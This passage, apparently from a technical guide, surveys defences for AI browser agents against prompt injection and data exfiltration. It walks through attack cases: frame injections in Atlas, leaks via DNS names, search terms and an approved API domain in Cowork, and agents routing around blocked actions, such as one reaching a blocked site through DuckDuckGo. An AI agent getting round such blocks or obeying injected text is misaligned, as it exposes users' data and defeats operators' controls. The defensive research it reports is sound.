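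| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
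| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The top four can read a frame from another origin and can type, so a successful injection could use them to get around the same-origin policy. Copilot can read every open tab but can't type what it finds into a page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the attack on Atlas. Their page contained a frame from another origin, a simple prompt injection and a form that submitted itself. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas included the frame's contents and typed the summary into the form, which sent it to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame stealing content from the page around it. That version is more worrying in practice because many websites carry advertisements in frames, whereas websites often block other sites from framing their private content.

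The researchers didn't find a working injection for the other three, though they weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. When they told the agents to do whatever a page instructed, Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. But that refusal came from the model, so the separation between websites on these products was only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack.

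Firefox limits its agent by design, giving it a page only when the user clicks a summary button. The button puts the text of the outer page into a fixed prompt and leaves out any frames. An injection might spoil the summary, but the agent has no way to act on it. In the University of Washington study, Firefox was the least risky product, but it was also the most limited and couldn't do the recruiter's job.

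Claude for Chrome was at the other extreme, because it could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. In a demonstration, it followed instructions from a frame and rewrote part of the surrounding page, although the user had to confirm this first.

The comparison describes these products as they were in early 2026, and OpenAI has since retired Atlas. In some cases, it also leaves unclear whether an agent was unable to do something or refused to do it. A buyer should ask the developer, because a better prompt injection can overcome a refusal.

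### How often data crosses between sites

Wang and colleagues built the SOPBench benchmark to measure these leaks. It has ten kinds of source page with private data, such as banking, email and pharmacy pages, and five kinds of destination page: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages are synthetic. In each run, the user gives the agent an ordinary task on a source page and then another on a destination page, where an attacker has planted an injection to obtain the private data. The run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

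One kind of source page is a recruitment portal with candidates' profiles, interview notes and offers. The table gives the violation rates for that portal with injections written by hand. BrowserOS and Comet used GPT-5.4, and Atlas used GPT-5.5.

| Destination | BrowserOS, 100 runs | Comet, 3 runs | Atlas, 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 33% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Discord | 54% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
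| GitHub | 59% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Reddit | 3% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Google Forms | 81% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each pairing only three times. One violation in three runs is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 91%, so the figures for individual pairings are very imprecise. Across all pairings, each browser leaked candidate data in 10 of 15 runs, which is enough to show a serious problem.

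Google Forms probably did worst because the attacker controls the whole form and the user has asked the agent to fill it in, so a question asking for a candidate's details looks like part of the task.

The 3% rate for Reddit rose to 49% for the same pairing when Wang and colleagues used a model to rewrite the injections repeatedly, testing each version on the browser. The other two browsers in the study, SeeAct and VisualWebArena, are older research systems and generally leaked more often than BrowserOS. Newer models may resist these injections better.

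BrowserOS also leaked data in 100% of runs in a test without an attacker. The destination page displayed the private page in a frame, and the user asked the agent to summarise everything on the page and write the summary into a text box. In doing so, the agent copied the private data into the destination page. But the researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an injection.

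### Applying origin rules to the agent

Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, extends the same-origin check to the text an agent carries. Suppose the recruitment agent has read a profile and is about to type "ten years in logistics" into the database. SOPGuard has five parts:

1. A label database stores each piece of text the agent has handled, the origins it came from, and any earlier entries it was based on.
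2. Labelling takes place whenever the agent reads a page. The profile's text enters the label database marked `https://network.example.com`.
3. Label propagation takes place when the agent produces new text. "Ten years in logistics" may not appear on the profile, because the model worked it out from a list of jobs. SOPGuard asks the model which entries it used and gives the new text their labels.
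4. Detection takes place when the agent tries to type. SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the origin of the page, which here is `https://crm.example.com`.
5. User confirmation follows if they differ. SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows a pop-up naming both origins, and the agent types the text only if the user approves.

SOPGuard cut the violation rate in BrowserOS to zero on the benchmark, both with and without an attacker. It made tasks take 2 to 6% longer and had no detectable effect on how many the agent completed. Transfers that the user approves don't count as violations, so the zero rate shows that users are protected only if they read the pop-ups.

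Label propagation is the weak part because it relies on the agent's own model. Code could instead label everything the agent writes with every origin it has visited, but that would cause constant false alarms. GPT-5.4 was usually accurate. With text from up to ten origins, the average overlap between its labels and the correct ones was at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match. An attacker can still try to persuade the model that the stolen text came from the destination page. If that worked, the labels SOPGuard checks would match. Such attacks raised the violation rate only slightly in a test on 100 cases, although Wang and colleagues accept that stronger ones may be possible.

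Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that origin rules are neither sufficient nor necessary. They found that 53 to 73% of their attacks succeeded against SOPGuard when they let the attacker dictate the model's answers after it had read untrusted text.

SOPGuard is also a poor fit for the recruiter, because the whole task is copying text between two origins. An agent that enters 40 profiles a day would cause at least 40 pop-ups, and the recruiter would soon approve them without looking. The company could instead approve one direction in advance, using code that lets text from the networking site into the database but blocks text going from the database to the networking site, which could expose candidates' records. Normal work would then cause no pop-ups, and the block would work provided the labels were right.

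Trail of Bits suggests a stricter rule that doesn't require working out where each piece of text came from. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere. Once the list contains one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin. Once it contains two, the agent can't send any requests, because nobody can tell which page influenced the model. Web searches return text from many sites, so Trail of Bits would allow them only while the list is empty.

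Code can enforce this rule completely, but under it the recruitment agent couldn't even open the database after reading a profile. The company could get around this by splitting the task between a reading agent and a data-entry agent. The second agent would still receive text from the networking site, so the company would be making a deliberate exception to the rule, but only for a few named fields.

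### Chrome's origin sets and critic

Google has to support tasks that nobody can specify in advance, so Chrome works out the permitted origins for each task. Parker described this design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025), and Google launched the agent, called auto browse, the following month (*Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, Bloomberg, 2026).

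For each session, the design keeps a set of read-only origins, whose pages the agent can read, and a set of read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't show its content to the model. For the recruiter's task, the networking site could be read-only and the database read-writable. A hijacked agent then couldn't paste one candidate's record into a message to another, because it couldn't type on the networking site. The agent also couldn't click "show more" to expand a long profile, so the company might need ordinary code to do that.

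When the planning model tries to visit a new origin, a gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planning model proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planning model tries again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

Some of these protections are ordinary code, while others depend on a model's judgement:

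| Protection | Code or model |
|---|---|
| Withholding content from origins outside the readable set | Code |
| Deciding whether a new origin is relevant to the task | Model, a variant of the critic |
| Deciding whether an action serves the user's goal | Model, the critic |
| Restricting web addresses written by the model to known, public ones | Code |
| Requiring confirmation before visiting a listed sensitive site, such as a bank | Code |
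| Scanning pages for prompt injection | Model |

The code reliably enforces the sets, but a model decides what goes into them. If the critic wrongly accepts an attacker's site as relevant, the code will let the agent use it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google hasn't explained how it determines relevance or how well the decision withstands malicious input.

Google reduces this risk by keeping web content away from the critic and the gating function. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so text in a hostile profile can't reach it directly. But the planner has read the profile, and the action it proposes may already reflect what the attacker wants. The critic would probably detect a proposal to open the recruiter's webmail, but it is much less likely to detect a false degree, because the user asked the agent to type a degree into the candidate's record.

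Even a read-only agent can leak data through the web addresses it opens. Chrome limits the model to addresses that are already public, so the model can't make up one that includes a candidate's salary.

Parker says the first version tracks only the read-writable set while Google learns how much the restrictions interfere with people's tasks. This may be why Gemini could still read frames from other origins in the Washington tests.

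Even the full design would have trouble with pages that combine content from several companies. Websites commonly run scripts from advertisers and other third parties, and whatever those scripts write into the page has the website's own origin, so Chrome's filter would treat it as the website's content. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) examined 1,270 real webpages and found that the browser's standard labels wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. The recruiter has a simpler version of this problem, because a hostile candidate's profile has the same origin as the networking site's own menus, and no origin rule can distinguish between them.

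### An allowlist for the recruitment agent

The recruitment agent doesn't need a model to choose its origins, because it uses the same two every day. A domain allowlist is a fixed list of the sites an agent may contact, with everything else refused. Vardanyan recommends one for every production agent and wants it enforced on the network connection, so that nothing the model reads can change it. The company's list could be as short as this:

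```
https://network.example.com    read
https://crm.example.com        read and write
everything else                refuse
```

If a hostile profile contains instructions to send candidates' records to an unfamiliar website, the connection fails whether or not the model notices anything wrong. The same restriction stops the agent from following a link in the profile to a page with a longer, more persuasive injection.

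A click on a link or an automatic redirect can take the browser to another site, so checking only the model's requests to open an address isn't enough. A filter on the network connection covers these too, but it also has to handle everything else a page loads. Iqbal cites a finding that the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 third parties. Allowing them all gives an attacker dozens of extra places to send data, but blocking them all may break the networking site. The company can block them by default, see which parts of the page stop working, and allow only the hosts that the profile and the candidate form need. It should keep those hosts on a separate list, so that a page can load a font or image from them but the agent can't open them as pages.

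The allowlist should also contain only exact host names. When Trail of Bits tested agentic browsers, it leaked data by making the agent look up nonexistent addresses under a permitted domain, with the data included in the host name. It also leaked data through Google Search by making the agent search for unusual terms that the site's owner could monitor. Allowing every address under `example.com`, or adding a search engine for convenience, would therefore undo much of the allowlist's benefit.

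The main drawback is that the agent can't read websites that aren't on its list. Designers and programmers often link to a portfolio on their own website, and the recruiter would have to open those links instead. The company could have a second agent read portfolios in a browser with no accounts and no access to the database, but adding every candidate's website to the main agent's list would defeat the list's purpose.

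An allowlist doesn't stop attacks that stay within a permitted site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, and when the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected names of contacts and snippets of other messages. If the agent could type, it could send them to the attacker through Instagram's own chat. The data never had to leave Instagram, so neither an allowlist nor the same-origin policy would have stopped the attack. The recruiter's networking site also has messages, and every candidate has an account there, which is a good reason to make that site read-only for the agent.

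### How files left Cowork through an approved domain

Anthropic's allowlist for Claude Cowork failed in a similar way. Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to approved domains. These included `api.anthropic.com`, the domain for Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to function.

That interface also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the launch, described an attack that used this. Anthropic later explained how it worked. The attacker got a malicious file into the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because its destination was `api.anthropic.com`.

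The filter had worked as designed. It checked which server the data was going to but not which account, and on a server with many customers, the account determines who receives the data. PromptArmor says the underlying flaw was already known and that Anthropic hadn't fixed it.

Anthropic fixed it by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect outgoing traffic. The proxy forwards a request to Anthropic's interface only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The check had to be in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

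Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there, including ones the designer never thought about.

The recruitment company may have the same problem. Many businesses rent their recruitment database from a supplier that serves all its customers from one address. An attacker could open an account with that supplier, and a hijacked agent could then log in to the attacker's account and enter candidates' details there. An allowlist wouldn't block this, because the traffic would go to the same address as the agent's normal work. The company could copy Anthropic's solution and use a proxy that accepts only the session token for the agent's own account. The proxy would have to decrypt the agent's traffic to see the token, so it would become part of the trusted computing base and need protection too.

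Even with a token check, a hijacked agent can do anything its own account allows. If the database can publish job adverts, the agent could put a candidate's salary in a public advert while using the right site and the right account. Before adding a domain to the list, the company should therefore review the site's functions and remove the ones the agent doesn't need from its account. Some harmful actions, such as overwriting a good record with a bad one, use functions the agent does need, and the company can stop those only by checking the action itself.

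## Checking each action in code before it runs

The execution layer is a convenient place to check each action because it carries out every tool call the model writes. It acts as a reference monitor if it compares each call with a policy and blocks any that violate the policy.

### A check on the button's label

Vardanyan's label check, mentioned earlier, asks the user to confirm any click on an element whose label contains "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password". In pseudocode:

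```
SENSITIVE = ["refund", "delete", "transfer", "password"]

function click(ref):
    element = find(ref)
    for word in SENSITIVE:
        if word in lowercase(element.label):
            if not user_confirms(element.label):
                return "Blocked"
    browser.click(element)
```

The execution layer must display the confirmation pop-up and read the answer itself, since a hijacked model could falsely report the recruiter's approval. It must also check every action in a bulk call, or the model could hide a deletion among 20 harmless form entries.

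The check catches honest mistakes too, such as a model picking the wrong button in a crowded toolbar.

### Making sure the element hasn't changed

Reading the label is useful only if the code inspects the same element that receives the click. Vardanyan's version numbers, described earlier, help ensure this. The reference `1:10` means element 10 in snapshot 1, so it fails once snapshot 2 replaces snapshot 1. Long identifiers that never repeat would also prevent mix-ups, but they would use more tokens because the model would have to read one for every element on the page.

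The version check depends on the code detecting that the page has changed, and pages often change on their own while the model is generating its next action. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on this problem, using nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Seven of the agents clicked at screen coordinates, and all seven clicked the wrong thing when a pop-up or advertisement moved into the spot they had chosen. The other three avoided this because they cited page elements instead, and a click on a missing element usually fails.

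All ten agents failed when the element stayed the same but its meaning changed. In one test, the user asked the agents to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding, and the agents bought it anyway. The "Buy" button itself had not changed, so attaching a version number to it might not have helped.

Jiang and colleagues fixed this with code that watches the page while the model plans. Just before the action, the code checks whether any text, element or layout has changed, and cancels the action if so. They added it to one of the vulnerable agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times without a failure. The code added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Warning the model about page changes in its prompt made no measurable difference.

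A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. The code may also cancel harmless actions on pages where advertisements keep refreshing. A candidate form usually changes less, so this should rarely affect the recruiter.

### How the keyword list fails

The keyword check is short enough to inspect and the model can't alter it, so it meets two of Anderson's three conditions. It fits the principles in Saltzer and Schroeder less well.

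A list of forbidden words allows everything its author didn't think of, which is the opposite of fail-safe defaults. "Remove candidate" and "Erase" get past the list, and so does "Export all", which could do more damage than a deletion. If the recruiter switches the database to German, the button is labelled "Löschen" and the check stops working without any error. The check also triggers a pop-up for a tab called "Transferable skills" because the name contains "transfer".

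The label may also be missing. Vardanyan notes that even well-known form builders have buttons without labels. If a button shows only a bin icon, a person can recognise it, but the check may receive an empty string as the label.

The website also writes the labels, so a hostile site can label a form's submit button "Next page". A model could click it even if it has never read any hostile text. The domain allowlist reduces this risk by keeping the agent away from such sites.

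The check also fails complete mediation, because it covers only the `click` tool. Vardanyan's agent has others that can have the same effect:

| Tool | How it can avoid the check |
|---|---|
| `press_key` | Tab moves to the "Delete" button and Enter activates it |
| `navigate` | On some sites, opening an address is enough to make a change |
| `drag` | The agent drags a record onto a bin |
| `handle_dialog` | The agent accepts a browser dialog that asks "Are you sure?" |

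A click at coordinates, which gives the code no label, is another route.

An agent may find these routes without an attacker's help. Vardanyan's system prompt tells the model never to repeat a failed action and to try a different element, tool or sequence instead. This helps when a menu won't open, but after a blocked deletion, the same instruction directs the model to look for a way around the block. So when the execution layer refuses an action on policy grounds, it should stop the task or alert a person rather than return the refusal as a technical error.

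Meng and colleagues saw something similar in experiments with Browser Use. When they blocked the agent from opening the website Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

### An allowlist of actions

The recruitment company can reverse the rule and list what the agent may do. In this version, every tool call goes through one function:

```
ALLOWED = [
    ("type",          "textbox",  "Full name"),
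    ("type",          "textbox",  "Job title"),
    ("type",          "textbox",  "Degree"),
    ("select_option", "listbox",  "Location"),
    ("click",         "button",   "Save candidate")
]

function run(call):
    if call.ref is missing or out of date:
        return "Refused"
    if page.origin != "https://crm.example.com":
        return "Refused"
    if page.record != record_for(current_profile):
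        return "Refused"
    element = find(call.ref)
    if (call.tool, element.role, element.label) not in ALLOWED:
        return "Refused"
    browser.perform(call, element)
```

The function refuses keyboard shortcuts, typed addresses, dialogs and coordinate clicks, even though the list doesn't mention them. The origin test makes the networking site read-only. The record test stops the agent from typing into another candidate's form, but only if ordinary code has already opened the right record.

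If the supplier renames "Save candidate" to "Save", the agent stops working because the new name isn't on the list of allowed buttons, and someone fixes the list that day. The keyword rule would no longer block a "Delete" button renamed "Remove", and nobody would notice until a record disappeared.

The allowlist still relies on a button's label to describe what a click does. The supplier's developers could update the "Save candidate" button to also email the candidate or publish the record to a partner's site without changing the label, and the function above would allow the click.

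### From a click to its meaning

The rule "do not delete my emails" is clear, but it doesn't specify which clicks to block. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the agent's action is a click at position (246, 1023), and code can't determine from those coordinates whether the click would delete anything. The agent could also delete emails with a keyboard shortcut, or by creating a filter that deletes messages as they arrive.

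This is the same semantic gap that prevents an operating system from enforcing rules about candidates. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, while rules written in terms of the user's goals may be too vague for code to enforce. The designer needs a level in between, where an action has a meaning and code can still stop it.

Meng and colleagues chose the HTTP request, the message a browser sends to a website's server. A request has a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it, an address, and sometimes a body containing the submitted data. Whether the agent deletes an email with the mouse or the keyboard, the browser normally has to send the server a request to delete it.

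### How ceLLMate checks requests

Their system, ceLLMate, is a Chrome extension that intercepts the requests from the agent's browser session. Some requests are easy to interpret. On GitLab, a POST to `https://gitlab.com/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a key that lets its holder connect to the user's account. Others are obscure, so ceLLMate uses an agent sitemap, a file that gives each security-relevant request on a website a name and a description. For the recruitment database, part of it might look like this:

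```
GET   /candidates/{id}           ViewCandidate
POST  /candidates                CreateCandidate
POST  /candidates/{id}           UpdateCandidate
POST  /candidates/{id}/delete    DeleteCandidate
GET   /export                    ExportCandidates
```

A model selects small policies for each task, and these policies refer to these names. An administrator can also write the policy directly, which suits an agent with one fixed job. ceLLMate turns the chosen policies into a lookup table and checks each request against it.

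Policies with conditions, such as the $50 limit on an Amazon order, take more work. The order request doesn't contain the total, so the sitemap also specifies where the total appears on the checkout page. The extension monitors that part of the page and stores the latest value, because the page may be gone by the time the request goes out.

If the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, the page may still show the old total. ceLLMate makes the agent wait for the effects of one action before it starts the next. A complete solution also depends on the website. Amazon, for example, disables its checkout button until the new total appears. A hijacked agent could also place two orders of $49 each. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count requests and allow only one.

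The recruitment company could use the same features to write its scope as a rule about requests:

```
POST  https://crm.example.com/candidates/{id}
      allow if id is the record that code opened for this profile
      allow only these fields: name, job_title, degree, location
      allow once per profile

any other request that changes data
      refuse
```

All three conditions have to hold. Creating a new record would need a similar rule. Some websites send every operation to one address and name the operation in the request body. For these websites, the check has to read the body as well.

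### What the tests found

Meng and colleagues tested enforcement on GitLab, with tasks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. When they reran WASP's own attacks, these succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models, so blocking them would have proved little. The researchers instead assumed that the attacker already had full control of the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted the attacker's goals, such as stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker as a collaborator.

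The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. The policy for those tasks forbade all the attackers' actions, so the result is good evidence that the enforcement works. It doesn't measure how often an attacker could do harm with the actions a policy allows.

ceLLMate added a modest delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300 entries. In practice, the model's processing time would hide most of this delay. The extension used about 25 MB of memory.

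Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues ran their system, COBRA, on 21 WASP attacks with and without sitemaps to measure how much the sitemap contributes (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026). COBRA uses a modified version of ceLLMate's request checker.

| Type of attack | Number | Blocked by a list of allowed sites | Blocked with sitemaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts another website | 5 | 5 | 5 |
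| Forbidden action on the same website | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Harmful wording in a permitted comment | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the 14, the user had asked for a comment on a GitLab issue, and the injection was meant to make the agent add a key giving access to the project. Both actions happen on the same site, so a domain allowlist can't allow one and block the other.

Checking the contents of a request matters too. In COBRA's own benchmark, 26 attacks changed a value in an otherwise permitted request. All 26 succeeded when the researchers switched off the checks on individual fields, and none succeeded with the checks on. In the recruiter's case, such an attack would put another candidate's number in the request's address when making a permitted update.

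### Where sitemaps come from

Meng and colleagues expect websites to publish agent sitemaps, much as they already publish files for search engines. They compare writing a sitemap to writing documentation for programmers, and they wrote one for GitLab by hand that covers 51 operations. But Zingrillo and colleagues observe that websites rarely publish anything like an agent sitemap. Some may not want to, because they earn money from advertisements that agents don't look at.

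Zingrillo and colleagues therefore built a tool that explores a website and drafts a sitemap. The drafts contained, without human corrections, every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on one benchmark and 18 of 26 on another. Someone still has to review each draft and update it when the site changes.

Meng and colleagues write that ceLLMate falls back to "the status quo" when a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, which suggests that a deletion request missing from the sitemap could go through unchecked. COBRA rejects any request that doesn't match an operation selected for the task. This is safer, though it will break more pages at first.

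The recruitment company's agent performs only a few operations, so a programmer can save a test record, note which requests the browser sends, and allow only those, without a complete sitemap. If the supplier changes the addresses in an update, the agent will stop until someone revises the list.

### When an allowed request does harm

ceLLMate checks whether the policy permits a request, and doesn't track what led the agent to send it. A hostile profile might tell the agent to replace a full work history with "See attached CV". The browser then sends an ordinary `UpdateCandidate` request for the right record, and the policy allows it. Labels on data, like those in SOPGuard, address part of this problem.

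Zingrillo and colleagues found the same limit in the last two WASP attacks, where only the wording of a comment was harmful. A rule can't verify that a candidate ever held a job, even if it restricts the job title to 80 characters.

Many websites send live updates over WebSockets, connections that stay open and carry a stream of messages. These messages are also hard to inspect because they are often in a format that only the website's own code understands, and Meng and colleagues leave them to future work. If the recruitment database saves edits over WebSockets, request rules may miss those edits, so the company should test for this before relying on the rules.

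### Page, request or server

The website's server can also check actions after the request arrives. The three places to run a check differ in what information is available and whose help is needed.

| | Page element | HTTP request | Website's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check can see | Labels, roles and text on the page | The method, address and contents of the request | Stored records, account permissions and the change about to happen |
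| Who must cooperate | The agent's developer, and the website if labels are to be reliable | Someone who writes a sitemap, ideally the website | The website |
| How it fails | Misleading labels, or another route to the same effect | Missing entries, or traffic the check can't read | A login shared with the user, or no knowledge of the task |

Website developers could make checks on page elements more reliable. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes a framework in which an application's developers map each part of a page to a resource, such as the calendar entries for one day. The framework blocks out any part the agent has no permission for, including delete buttons. A mistake in the mapping would expose the wrong parts. The choice of permissions matters too, because "write" in the paper's calendar example covers deleting as well as editing. Developers of a database who want to allow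 only editing would need to define deletion as a separate action.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a website lists its rules for agents. The rules might forbid clicks on elements with a certain marker, or limit posts to ten an hour. Agents that follow the rules get access, and the site's firewall tries to block the rest. If a developer puts the file into the model's prompt, a prompt injection could override the rules, so the execution layer should read the file and enforce them.

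A check below the level of the request has too little information to tell safe actions from harmful ones. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for programming agents, gives the example that downloading a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both look to the operating system like an encrypted connection to a numerical address. But the operating system can make sure that nothing bypasses the request check. AgentBouncer has it block every outside connection except those to a proxy, which examines each request's method, address and body. ceLLMate's extension is easier to install, but it relies on other extensions not interfering with the same requests.

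Checks on the server are the most complete because the server handles every change to the database, including those that arrive through WebSockets, so the agent can't avoid them by using a different tool. The server can also close the timing gap that Jiang and colleagues found, because a database can check a record and change it in one step. If a colleague edits a candidate's record while the agent is working on it, the server can reject the agent's outdated version.

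A server can apply special rules to agents only if it can tell that a request comes from one. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each request include information about the agent and its purpose, so the server can apply the matching rules from a published file called `agents.txt`. This helps only if the server can trust that information. The recruitment agent avoids this problem by logging in with a separate account, which identifies it as an agent.

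Even then, the server doesn't track which profile the agent has just read. An account with permission to edit records can usually edit all of them, so a hijacked agent could overwrite thousands of candidates' records one by one. The company's code tracks the current profile, so it can block requests to edit any other.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to consist of several checks in different places, provided they together cover every relevant action and the agent can't bypass them. For the recruitment agent, the database account would prevent deletion and export, and the request rule would limit each session to one record and a few fields. The allowlist of page elements would stop most mistakes earlier and produce a log the recruiter can read, since "tried to click Delete candidate" is clearer than the address of a blocked request.

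If the company has time for only one of these, it should choose the restricted account. An administrator can usually set it up without writing any code, and it will still block an export after the supplier redesigns its pages.

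## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

The recruitment company has now limited its agent to one record and a few fields, but text in a hostile profile can still affect what the agent writes in them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a "gate" because it only determines whether the agent may use a resource. Information-flow control governs how data is used after access is granted. It labels data by source and permitted readers, and enforces rules on where the data may go and what it may influence. Under such rules, text from a profile could fill in a candidate's record but couldn't cause the agent to send an email.

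Data injection can change what an agent's action contains or which action it takes. Kim, Choi and Lee call it an unsafe data flow when planted data ends up inside an action the user wanted, as when a false degree goes into the database. They call it an unsafe control flow when planted data determines which action the agent takes. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds an attacker's guide whose steps install malicious software. A recruiter would create a similar risk by asking the agent to reject anyone without a driving licence, because a candidate's false claim to have one would then change whether the agent rejects them, as well as what it types.

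### Labels for integrity and confidentiality

The theory dates from the same period as Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most protection mechanisms controlled access to a file but not where its contents could go afterwards, so someone with access to a secret file could copy it into a public one.

In Denning's model, every piece of information has a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. The operator ⊕ combines classes. If a program computes a value from a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

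class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

For example, a report that draws on someone's medical and financial records may go only to a place cleared for both. Denning also showed that if each step obeys the rule, any sequence of steps does too. A monitor can therefore check an agent's actions one at a time, without predicting which actions will follow.

Systems for agents usually give data a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it's trustworthy enough to influence important actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how these labels combine. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people allowed to read all the sources may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary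 of both.

The recruiter's data might have these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| A candidate's public profile | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The recruiter's salary note in the database | Trusted | The recruiter and the database |
| A summary of the profile and the note | Untrusted | The recruiter and the database |

In an ordinary program, code can trace which variables went into a result. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, so it is safest to assume that everything the model has read influenced everything it writes. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies this assumption with a "current label" that gets stricter as the agent reads. After the agent fetches a page from an untrusted site, it can no longer write anywhere that requires the user's own level of trust.

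Under that rule, reading a single profile would make the recruitment agent untrusted for the rest of the session. Designers therefore try to let the agent work with strangers' text without reading it.

### From two models to FIDES

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes data between them.

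If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model outputs a request to summarize `$VAR1`, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2` and shows it to the user. The privileged model handles only the two names. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and one mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection.

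It also had a flaw, which the CaMeL paper identified two years later. Willison (2025) recounts the example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so hostile text there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan doesn't change, but the document goes to the attacker.

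CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan as a short program, and a special interpreter runs it while recording where each value came from. Since the address came from the notes, the interpreter can require the user's approval before sending the document there, unless the address is already trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email can't make this distinction.

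CaMeL fixes its plan early, which works poorly in a browser because the next click often depends on the page. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes. FIDES hides a result from the model only if showing it would make the context's label stricter. The model can also query a quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a policy may let it influence actions that free text can't.

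On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack that its policies covered, whereas 152 succeeded against an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, now an old model, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the ordinary tasks in each of the benchmark's four environments, while the undefended agent completed 70% to 99%. Many of the failures were by design. For example, some banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, but FIDES blocks payments triggered by untrusted instructions.

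### Masking strangers' text on a page

FIDES relies on tools that return separate fields, such as an email's sender and body. A web page is harder to label because it mixes the site's own menus with text from users and advertisers. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), the site's owner marks every element they can't vouch for, and code covers those elements with placeholders before the agent sees the page.

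The agent can ask a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the answer has to be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. These formats can't carry an instruction to visit another site, but they also can't carry a job title unless the company can list every possible one in advance. The researchers also built a version that returns text if the user approves it, but the recruiter would then have to approve most of the fields in every record.

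An attacker can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer of the right type. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent goes through a masked list of projects, asking whether each one is named "dotfiles", and stops at the first yes. If a hostile project name produces a false yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking, and suggest checking all candidates at once and treating several matches as a sign of tampering. The recruitment agent avoids the problem because ordinary code opens the right record.

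### How SPIDES decides what the model sees

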